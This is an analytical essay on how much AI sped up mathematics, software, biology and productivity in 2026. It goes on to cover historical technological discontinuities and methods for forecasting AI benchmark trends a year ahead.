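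People did little of the mathematics. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that nearly all the results came from a single prompt, which told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was "open". Each solution took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covers an earlier batch, says that staff helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs but that the mathematical arguments came from the model. Some mathematicians suspect that in October the model even posed some of the problems, because the questions were so specific. The release is therefore closer to research that AI does alone than to AI-assisted research.

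About 42 percent of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 others. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4 percent of the total, which is a minimum because it counts only problems found in the first days. Sutherland expects most results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

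thezvi replies that many mathematicians would love to find a mistake, so they would have found a lot more by now if the model's own checking were poor. This is a strong argument for the famous results, which dozens of experts opened at once. It is much weaker for a manuscript on a narrow question that perhaps nobody outside OpenAI has read.

Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Another specialist might have picked a different seven. Relevance still matters because a correct answer to a question that few people care about adds to the count of theorems without doing much for mathematics.

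Checking is slow even when the question matters. If a specialist needed two weeks per manuscript, the remaining 719 would take nearly 30 years of one person's time. Three hundred specialists could finish in about five weeks, but only if every manuscript went to someone who knew the subject and was willing to drop other work. Some of the writing is also hard to follow, which makes checking harder. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

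The best results were still extraordinary. One concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that all the "non-trivial" points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero have a real part of exactly 1/2. The function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. OpenAI's model produced a proof that none of these points has a real part above 7/8. Earlier results had excluded them only from a region that narrowed further up the complex plane. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich says in Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that the proof would be worth "an instant Fields Medal" if a human had done it.

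### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the whole Riemann hypothesis, consisting of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, which he had written with Claude. The next day, the organisation that develops Lean and the group behind Mathlib, its library of established mathematics, endorsed a statement certifying the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as having "full confidence" that it is correct.

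A Lean proof can mislead in three main ways, and reviewers checked this one for each. The code might prove something easier than the Riemann hypothesis, so two separate tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's existing definition. The proof might rest on a hidden assumption, but unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports Sutherland's finding that the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean itself might have a bug, but several proof-checking programs, written independently in different programming languages, also accepted the proof, and they are unlikely to share a bug.

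According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), some further checks were still running on 22 November, but none of the completed ones had found an error. The checks also covered a generalised version of the Riemann hypothesis, for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broader families for which mathematicians conjecture something similar.

Alpöge contributed substantially, at least at the start. By his account, he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances beyond his own command of the subject. For example, International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that he credits Claude with choosing the length of a chain of steps called theta lifts. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote. This fits the definition of AI-assisted research better than OpenAI's release does, but the account of who did what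 comes from an Anthropic employee.

Mathematicians quickly accepted that the Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, but understanding it and deciding whether it earns the prize are taking longer. Before the checks finished, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard put the chance that the proof was right at 98 to 99 percent. He is delighted that the problem is solved but notes that no human yet fully understands the solution. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, normally requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president says in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it wrote its rules "in a pre-AI era" and has not decided whether to award the prize.

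AI may also help people understand the proof sooner. According to thezvi, Anthropic has used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At 50 lines to a page, that is a cut from about 350,000 pages to about 1,500. A team of specialists could work through 1,500 pages, although a short proof in Lean isn't necessarily easy to follow.

### How much sooner?

A problem's age is a poor guide to how much time AI saved. The Riemann hypothesis had gone unproved for 167 years, but mathematicians might not have needed another 167 to prove it without AI. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete proof that he had worked on for nearly 12 years without AI. According to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026), his former doctoral adviser, Brian Conrad, found the draft credible. Incomplete proofs of famous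 conjectures often have gaps that nobody can fill. But if somebody completes this one soon, AI will have brought the result forward by a few years at most.

The same difficulty arises with the Navier–Stokes problem, which is to determine whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI announced a solution on 8 September, after running about 10,000 AI agents at once for 88 hours. It had started the work because it heard that rivals were close to a solution. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) identifies the rivals as Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, and reports Buckmaster's complaint that OpenAI's solution used the approach they had been following. They also alleged that OpenAI had used their unpublished work, which the company denies.

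If Alpöge and Buckmaster were a month from the answer, OpenAI's enormous effort produced it a month sooner. But Alpöge and Buckmaster had been using AI too, including OpenAI's own coding agent. The gain over mathematicians working without AI might be decades, but nobody can observe what they would have done. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI's solution involves an external force acting on the fluid, and that mathematicians still have to decide whether this meets the terms of the original problem.

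The case that AI has greatly sped up mathematics is stronger for the field as a whole than for any single theorem, because it is very unlikely that people would have solved this many old problems in one autumn without AI. But "hundreds of problems in a day" overstates the rate, because OpenAI held its results back for weeks and then published them together. Calculating a speed-up factor would require a fixed list of problems and a count of how many were solved in each three-month period. Epoch AI's list of 68 problems is the closest thing to this, and a quarter of them were solved in under three months.

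Some experts were surprised. Jonathan Keating of Oxford never expected to see even the October result in his lifetime, and he calls the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking" in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. Anthropic had said in August that it didn't expect the methods Claude was then using to lead to a proof.

The Riemann proof is immediately useful within mathematics. Mathematicians have long published theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis is true, and those whose assumptions the new proof covers are now proven without that condition.

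The matrix multiplication result from OpenAI's model may not speed up computing in practice. Multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, accounts for much of the world's computing, including the training of AI models. For very large *n*, multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes roughly *n*^ω steps. The schoolbook method has ω = 3, the best known value was about 2.37, and the model lowered it to 2.25. For *n* = 10,000, the new exponent would mean about a third as many steps as the previous best, since 10,000^0.12 is about 3. However, the formula omits a constant multiplier, which for methods of this kind can be so large that simpler methods are faster on any matrix that fits in a computer. thezvi quotes a commentator who says that nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

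Cryptography might be the first field where AI has large practical effects. In early December, thezvi reported that American security agencies had issued a joint statement on recent cryptographic advances, and that the government and eight technology companies were urging a rapid switch to new forms of encryption. He did not yet know what the advances were. It is too early to say what AI contributed or whether the autumn's mathematics played any part.

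### Software

Individual accounts of AI-assisted programming describe very large speedups. thezvi mentions that Eli Tyre spent 70 hours at the screen over two months building software with Claude. An Anthropic model estimated that the same work would previously have taken at least 7,000 hours, a hundred times as long. But a computer can only test whether software works, not whether anyone needs it. Even if the estimate is right, Tyre probably wouldn't have spent 7,000 hours on the software, so the gain is only what it is worth to him.

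MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent. Releases of finished software rose by 30 percent, and downloads did not increase correspondingly.

Coding activity rose 180 percent, to 2.8 times its earlier level, while releases rose to only 1.3 times their earlier number, so there is now more than twice as much coding activity per release. Some of that activity may be wasted, and some may go into bigger or better releases, which a count of releases doesn't measure. Some of the gain may also be delayed by slower steps, since people still have to decide what to build, review the code and answer for it when it fails.

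Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. If AI helps a developer fix a program's worst bugs, existing users benefit even if nobody new downloads it. Users' attention is also limited, so if a third more programs compete for the same number of users, average downloads per program fall even if every program has improved. Although the extra software may still be valuable, the flat downloads show that coding activity can nearly triple with little visible change for users.

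### A materials study that collapsed

In late 2024, a study seemed to show that AI increased the output of materials research at every stage, from discovery to prototype. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* on more than 1,000 scientists at a large American company that had given an AI tool to some research teams before others. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and produced 17 percent more product prototypes. Two leading MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work.

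A computer scientist with experience in materials research then raised doubts about the paper. MIT reviewed it confidentially and announced in May 2025 that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be removed from the public archive where Toner-Rodgers had posted it. MIT did not publish its detailed findings, citing student privacy.

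The paper was persuasive partly because its reported gains shrank, as one would expect, from discoveries to patents to products. It also reported that the best scientists gained most because they were better at judging the AI's suggestions. Experts found these results plausible, and hardly anyone else had measured AI's effect on a whole research laboratory. Such measurements are still lacking. Anyone who raised their estimate of AI's effect on science because of the 44 percent figure should have lowered it again in 2025. The paper's failure removes one piece of evidence that AI helps materials research, but it doesn't show that AI is useless there.

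### Biology and medicine

Biologists can rarely settle a claim quickly, and even AI's contribution can be hard to establish. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen objected. According to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026), the group says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

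The dispute is partly about credit, but it also affects estimates of the speed-up. If Claude found the system from public data alone, it quickly did what might have taken a laboratory years. If it worked from the group's findings, most of the slow work was already done and Claude helped with the last part, which could still be valuable. A count of AI discoveries would include one either way, though the time saved could differ by years.

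In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial to test whether AI models help people with little experience do laboratory work. They assigned 153 people to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group.

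Those percentages are four people out of 77 in the AI group and five out of 76 in the other. One more success in the AI group would have made the two almost equal, and a trial of this size would usually miss even a doubling of the success rate. The individual tasks are more informative, because far more people completed them. The AI group did better on four of the five, and the researchers estimated from the pooled results that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.6 times, so they couldn't rule out that AI had no effect or made success less likely.

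The trial used models from mid-2025, and their successors are much better at answering questions about biology. But the remaining difficulty is largely manual. A novice who contaminates a dish of cells may not notice, and so may not know what to ask. We can learn little from the trial about professional biologists, who already have the manual skills and might gain more from help with planning and analysis.

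**Drugs in trials.** Medicine has a longer record because companies were using AI to find drugs well before chatbots existed. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, compared with a historical average of 40 to 65 percent. About 40 percent passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug seems to work, and that is close to the usual rate.

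This suggests that AI has been better at designing molecules that the body tolerates than at finding ones that treat the disease. Even so, if 85 percent of candidates pass the first phase rather than 50 percent, and nothing else changes, 1.7 times as many reach approval. But only about ten molecules had completed the second phase, so the true success rate there could easily be 20 or 60 percent rather than the observed 40. Some companies may also have picked well-understood biological targets, where any method would have had better odds.

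Rentosertib, from the company Insilico Medicine, is a harder test because AI helped to choose both the target and the molecule. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Xu, Ren and colleagues reported a trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. However, each group had fewer than 20 patients, and the trial was designed mainly to test safety. Larger and longer trials are needed to show whether the benefit is real.

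None of this evidence concerns the AI systems of 2026. A molecule that one of them designed this year is unlikely to finish its trials before the 2030s. AI has not yet transformed medicine, but that would be true even if this year's models had just made drug discovery twice as productive.

### Productivity across the economy

National statistics measure the combined effect of these gains and everything else that affects output. An assessment published in Mint around February 2026 put American productivity growth in 2025 at about 1.9 percent, just below the long-run average of roughly 2 percent and well below the rate during the internet boom.

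The article also gives a rough estimate of AI's contribution to productivity growth. People used generative AI for 4.1 percent of working hours in late 2024 and 5.7 percent by mid-2025, an increase of 1.6 percentage points. Studies in real workplaces typically find that AI makes people 15 to 30 percent more productive at the tasks they use it for. Multiplying that increase by these gains gives 0.24 to 0.48 percentage points of extra productivity growth, which the article rounds to 0.25 to 0.5.

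The article calls even this estimate almost certainly too generous, because the estimate assumes that workers use all the time they save productively. In one survey, nine in ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity. Research at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimated that underlying productivity gains were close to zero after excluding the effect of the investment boom, much of which is spending on AI data centres. That spending counts towards output when companies build the centres, even if the AI in them never makes anyone more productive.

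These numbers cover 2025, before the models that produced the autumn's mathematical results. They are also a poor measure of AI's effect on research, because researchers work a tiny share of all hours. If every mathematician became ten times as productive, the national figures would barely move. Any effect of faster research on productivity would come later, once companies had turned discoveries into products and reorganised their work around them. Similarly, factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, when they redesigned their factories around electric power.

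AI's effect could show up in the productivity figures sooner than that if its use in ordinary work spreads quickly. If AI makes workers 25 percent more productive during the hours they use it, it would add one percentage point to productivity growth in any year when the share of working hours spent using it rose by four points. In the months up to mid-2025, that share rose by less than two points.

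## How often technologies have jumped ahead of their trend

The measured speed-ups in AI and AI-assisted research cover at most a few years. Older technologies have much longer records, which forecasters can use to estimate how often progress leaps far ahead of its trend. The largest count of such leaps is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, latest edition March 2021) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. The group calls such a leap a discontinuity, meaning a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate.

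### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers start with a measure that has a long record, such as the highest temperature at which any known material is a superconductor (a material that conducts electricity with no resistance). They decide whether a straight line or an exponential curve better describes the earlier trend. AI Impacts (2019) takes the earlier rate to be the average progress per year between the first and last points of that trend. Then

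jump in years = (new record − old record) / earlier yearly rate − years since the old record

For an exponential trend, the same formula uses the logarithms of the records. A jump of at least 10 years is "substantial" and one of at least 100 years is "large". A researcher also judges whether the jump is "robust", meaning it lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. If the earlier data are sparse or erratic, only a very big jump counts as robust.

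The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose from about 4 kelvin (4 degrees above absolute zero) in 1911 to 35 kelvin in 1986, or 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 physicists found a ceramic that superconducts at 93 kelvin. The extra 58 degrees equal 141 years of progress at the old rate. Since the gain took only one year, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts it 140 years ahead of the trend.

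Subtracting the elapsed time made more difference for the 1986 record than for the one a year later. The 1986 record was 12 degrees above the 1973 record, a gain equal to about 39 years of progress at the earlier rate. Thirteen years had passed between the two, so the jump was only about 26 years. By this method, a field that stalled for a century and then made up all the lost ground at once would not count as having jumped.

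The 1987 discovery was probably also a surprise in the strict sense. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that physicists had thought their leading theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin.

Penicillin is a famous advance that fails the test. Doctors credit it with a steep fall in syphilis, but AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) finds that American deaths from the disease never fell more than about five years ahead of trend. Even that drop came around 1940, two years before the country had enough home-produced penicillin to treat ten people. The older treatment with arsenic and bismuth seems to have cured over 90 percent of the patients who completed it, but it was toxic and took about a year, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received a full dose. Penicillin took about eight days and was a huge improvement for patients, but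 nobody has good figures on how burdensome each treatment was, and the arsenic drugs had also been a huge improvement on mercury.

With nuclear weapons, the answer depends on the measure. The energy in a kilogram of explosive had less than quadrupled between early gunpowder and 1942, which is one doubling in about 600 years. The first atomic bombs were some 2,400 times better than the best chemical explosive. That is just over 11 doublings, so AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* arrives at a jump of roughly 7,000 years. But there was no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT itself had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. (The TNT price leaves out the rest of the weapon, so the comparison is rough.)

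### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

The latest edition covers 38 trends, in which 63 events caused jumps of at least ten years. Ten of these events caused robust jumps of more than a century.

| Event | Year | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | c. 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 8,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | About 2,100 |
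| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | About 1,300 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | About 230 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | About 350 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | About 130 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
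| High-temperature superconductor | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Of the other 53 events, Grace counts five that caused smaller but robust jumps, of between 10 and 100 years. In the remaining 48 cases, the earlier trend was too unclear for the departure from it to be remarkable.

Some of the large jumps were not very useful. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but apparently never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun shot shells 25 miles into the air, but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Jumps were most common on measures of a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size. These measures had 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for the others. None of the six measures of how well a product did its main job had a jump of more than a century's progress. It seems to be easier to leap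 ahead on one feature by sacrificing others. This is a reason to be cautious about AI benchmarks, which often measure one narrow skill.

A jump can also be predictable. Planes became faster throughout the 1910s, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first plane to do so, in 1919, was around four times as fast as the fastest liner. Anyone who had followed the speed and range of planes could have predicted this jump. The jump to missiles was similarly predictable, because a ballistic missile has to fly at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic.

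AI Impacts found an average of roughly 0.001 large, robust jumps per year per trend. A given measure therefore has about a 0.1 percent chance of such a jump in any year and a 1 percent chance in a decade.

That average includes long ancient periods with poor data and little progress. Nine of the ten events have happened since 1850, and they caused 11 jumps because two of them affected two measures each. If all 38 trends had full records from 1850 to 2020, the rate would be 11 jumps in 6,460 years of data, or 0.17 percent a year for each trend. Many of the records are shorter, so the modern rate for this group is somewhat higher.

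For technology in general, though, AI Impacts considers its figures a loose upper bound. The researchers collected about 90 suggestions of possible jumps, partly by offering a bounty and by searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises, so their sample overrepresents technologies that jumped.

The number and size of the jumps also depend on which curve the researchers use as the trend. Two measures of the size of Royal Navy battleships had 17 substantial jumps between them when compared with linear or exponential growth, but none when compared with a hyperbola, a curve that keeps steepening until it shoots up without limit. With a hyperbola, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of the trend instead of 400. The researchers may have missed some jumps, though, because they examined some trends for only a short period.

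### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a list on Wikipedia, whose editors presumably weren't looking for jumps. He read about each one, mostly in its Wikipedia entry, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He considered 12 of the jumps big, or 24 percent of the list. He then assumed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving 4 of 50, or 8 percent.

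For technologies with a big jump, the jump came an average of 88 years after 1750, or after the technology began if that was later. This suggests a chance of about 1 percent a year for a technology that jumps at some point, and about 0.1 percent a year for one picked at random. The 0.1 percent figure matches AI Impacts' rate, but this is partly luck, because the average wait would have been over 1,000 years if Sempere had counted from the first mention of each technology.

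He warns that his interest in jumps may have led him to see too many of them. But he thinks AI Impacts rejects real jumps when the old data are poor, as with the fall in book prices after the invention of printing.

A researcher from the AI Impacts project replied by comparing the two samples, which had eight technologies in common. Sempere had rated seven of the eight as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts had found large, robust jumps in three of those seven. That is more than the one third Sempere assumed, and would raise his estimate from 4 technologies to about 5. Sempere answered that one case more or less means little in a sample of eight.

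The researcher also objected that some entries on the list, such as robotics, cover a whole family of technologies. A jump in any member counts as a jump for the family, so the rate for a single technology could be much lower. Sempere found big jumps in 24 percent of the broad entries and 24 percent of the narrow ones. This is some evidence against the objection, although he classified the entries himself.

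For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to a 30 percent chance of a large, robust jump at some point and, if one is going to happen, a 2 percent chance of it each year. Multiplying the two gives 0.6 percent a year. He admitted that he had no principled way of making the adjustment, and noted that one might apply these rates only while people still do the research.

### Is AI like ships and bridges?

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who have both worked on AI risk for many years, disagree about whether this history is a good guide to AI.

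Christiano argued that when something is obviously very valuable, many people work on it and try many approaches, so most progress in fields with a lot of spending is gradual by most measures. A new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and in an important field people notice it and invest in it well before it takes the lead. He gave solar power, digital computers and early cars as examples. Observers can plot the progress of both approaches and see roughly when the new one will overtake the old. He saw no strong reason why AI should be an exception.

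*The abruptness of nuclear weapons* argues that the case for a jump was much stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology, because physics allows only certain kinds of stored energy and the gap between chemical and nuclear energy is huge.

Yudkowsky also compares AI to nuclear physics, but to a different event. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) explains that he is thinking of a nuclear pile, which quickly goes from almost inert to extremely reactive when each splitting atom causes, on average, more than one other atom to split. An AI system that improves itself might cross a similar threshold. In that case, trends in ships and bridges are a poor guide, because a bigger ship doesn't help anyone design the next one. Christiano replied that this argument works only if one rejects his own premises about investment and gradual progress altogether.

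The feedback formula used earlier for AI research helps show where Yudkowsky and Christiano differ. It puts progress at 1/(1 − *k*) times its speed without feedback, where *k* is the number of further improvements that each improvement brings. As *k* rises in even steps from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the speed goes from 2 times to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10. So a steady rise in *k* can speed up progress very steeply, as Yudkowsky expects. But people would also see progress run at two, three and five times its old speed before it grew without limit, which is the kind of warning Christiano expects. The warning is less useful the faster *k* rises, and if *k* goes from 0.5 to 1 within one generation of models, there may be no time to react.

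Another critic objected that important new ideas are hard to predict, and that they often change the rate of progress even if their first versions barely beat the old record. Christiano partly agreed. He thought it reasonably likely that AI would look fairly different within 20 years, but rather unlikely within five. If he is right, current trends are a much better guide to next year than to the 2040s.

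### Mythos and the ten-year threshold

AI Impacts examined progress in chess programs and image recognition and found no substantial jump in either. Chess programs improved so smoothly that one four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out. In image recognition, the AlexNet neural network mislabelled only 16.4 percent of the pictures in a 2012 competition, while every other entry up to then had mislabelled at least 25 percent. Many people date the present AI boom from this result, but AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it less than ten years ahead of trend. That estimate is weak because the trend was based on only two years of earlier competitions.

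The same method can be applied to Claude Mythos Preview, which by one estimate brought more than eight months of progress in two. That estimate assumes that Anthropic's capability index rose 4.28 times as fast from Claude Opus 4.6 onwards as before, so two months at the new pace equal 8.6 months at the old one. Scores read off Anthropic's chart suggest a smaller gain of about 8 points, which would take about six months at the old rate of 15.7 points a year. Subtracting the two months that passed from each estimate gives a jump of between four and six and a half months.

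This is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, so Marcus had some reason to say the model was close to trend. But he was referring to the ECI, while the claim of a jump relied on Anthropic's own version of it, which includes internal benchmarks and isn't directly comparable.

But the lack of a ten-year jump in AI is weak evidence that its progress is smooth, because in a field that moves this fast a ten-year jump would have to be enormous. From 2019 to 2025, METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months. To land ten years ahead of that trend, the successor to a model with a 12-hour horizon would need a horizon of about 1.7 million hours, or more than 800 years of full-time work. In the discussion of Sempere's estimate, one participant imagined a secret American AI project costing a trillion dollars, when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. Even that project would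 have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend, given how fast AI projects were then growing.

Comparing a jump with the usual scatter around the trend is more informative. Mythos Preview was only months ahead, but it was unusual by this measure because it was much further above Anthropic's earlier trend than Claude Opus 4.7 was days later.

A jump in a model's size may also leave its performance on trend. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the largest earlier language model, released only months before. Yet its error in predicting text seems to have fallen about as much as the trend implied.

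### Jumps that come from percentages

Test scores can seem to jump even if AI improves at a steady rate. Suppose a model's log-odds of success, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), rise by two units with each generation.

| Generation | Log-odds | Score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.9 | 0.1% | – |
| 2 | −4.9 | 0.7% | 0.6 |
| 3 | −2.9 | 5% | 4 |
| 4 | −0.9 | 28% | 23 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 74% | 46 |
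| 6 | 3.1 | 95.5% | 21 |

The score rises from 0.7 percent to 5, 28 and then 74 percent, so a forecaster who adds two units of log-odds each time predicts every step correctly. One who instead expects the last gain in percentage points to repeat predicts 9 percent rather than 28, then 51 percent rather than 74.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI systems have to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, give little reason to think that progress sped up in August 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI system scored 0.5 percent when the test came out in March 2026, although people can solve all of the environments. The foundation later reported scores of 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The best score therefore rose by 30 points in about four months and then by 33 in six weeks. But if the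 score is treated as a probability of success, the log-odds rose at a similar rate in both periods, by about 1.1 units a month in the first and 1.0 in the second. Three scores are too few to establish a trend.

People could still reasonably have been surprised, because even a forecaster who understood the shape of the curve in March could not have told from a score of 0.5 percent how fast AI would advance along it.

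Log-odds can also mislead, especially near the top of the scale. On the same day in September, Astra also scored 99.9 percent with a different harness (the software that connects a model to the test), which used features OpenAI had designed to help the model manage its working information. That score is 6.4 units of log-odds above 62.7 percent, a bigger difference than the whole rise since March. Comparing Opus 5's 30 percent with Astra's 99.9 would mistake the effect of changing the harness for a leap in ability. The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the figure to compare with other models.

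QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026. The log-odds of the score rose by 6.6 in those 14 months, or a little under 0.5 a month. If they had risen at a constant rate, the score would have reached 28 percent after about four months and 74 percent after about eight and a half.

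Part of the rise may come from corrections to the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, during a revision that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. If the official answer to a problem was wrong, a model that solved it correctly got no credit, so the early scores may have been too low.

People who design benchmarks also choose problems that current AI systems can't solve, since a test that every system passes is no use. New tests therefore tend to start at the flat bottom of the curve, before the steep part. As long as designers keep making such tests and AI keeps improving, some test will show a spectacular gain in most years, even if the underlying rate of progress never changes.

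### Rare jumps and frequent surprises

Large jumps are much rarer than surprising gains. If each measure has a 0.1 percent chance of a century-sized jump each year, someone who follows 37 measures should expect one such jump about every 27 years, but nearly two surprising gains every year.

How surprising a result is depends on how confident the forecast was. If she expected Mythos Preview to be on trend, with a standard deviation of two months of progress, a model at least five months ahead would be a 1-in-160 event for her, but much too small a jump for AI Impacts to count. So AI could beat forecasts every year without ever making a large jump.

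Changes in the rate of progress are more common in the historical record. Grace found at least one fairly sharp change in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 jump, for example, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year, 14 times as fast as before. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds up, a forecaster who sees AI jump ahead of its trend should raise her estimates of both its current level and how fast it will improve next year.

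## Forecasting AI progress one year ahead

The usual way to forecast next year's AI is to fit a trend to past results and extend it. If a measure doubles every *T* days, then

level after *d* days = level now × 2^(*d*/*T*)

Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days if the trend starts in 2019, 131 days if it starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a doubling time of roughly four months, or 120 days.

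| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in a year | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Models since 2019 | 3.6× | 44 hours |
| 131 days | Models since 2023 | 6.9× | 83 hours |
| 120 days | Anthropic's estimate | 8.2× | 99 hours |
| 89 days | Models since 2024 | 17× | 206 hours |

The slowest and fastest forecasts differ almost fivefold, although METR derived both doubling times from the same chart. Fitting the trend to a long period includes years of slower growth that may no longer be relevant, while a short period contains so few models that one or two unusually good ones can change the slope.

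Cotra's January forecast shows how much depends on this choice. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of just under five hours. Extrapolating from its release to the end of 2026 gives about 20 hours with a 196-day doubling time and about 110 hours with an 89-day one. Cotra guessed 24 hours. In February she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours, close to what the faster trend would have given in January. But METR published the 89-day figure two weeks after her January forecast, and she had good reason to distrust a trend based on so few models.

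One way to choose between trends is to hide the latest data, fit each candidate curve to the rest and see which best predicts the hidden part. Epoch AI did this with straight lines, hyperbolas and other curves when it looked for acceleration. A curve that fits the earlier data only by following noise tends to do badly on this test. The test can't detect a change that begins after the data end.

Forecasters therefore also need a view on why the trend sped up. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the speedup to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. When reinforcement learning used only a small share of a company's computing power, the company could multiply that share quickly, but it can't keep doing so once the share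 is large. The argument is plausible, but it covers only one source of progress, and another picked up in 2026.

### Where the line starts

The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. At 120 days per doubling, that is more than 14 months of progress, so the uncertainty about AI's level in February was larger than the progress expected over the next year. Forecasting from a trend line fitted to many models, rather than from the latest score alone, reduces this problem.

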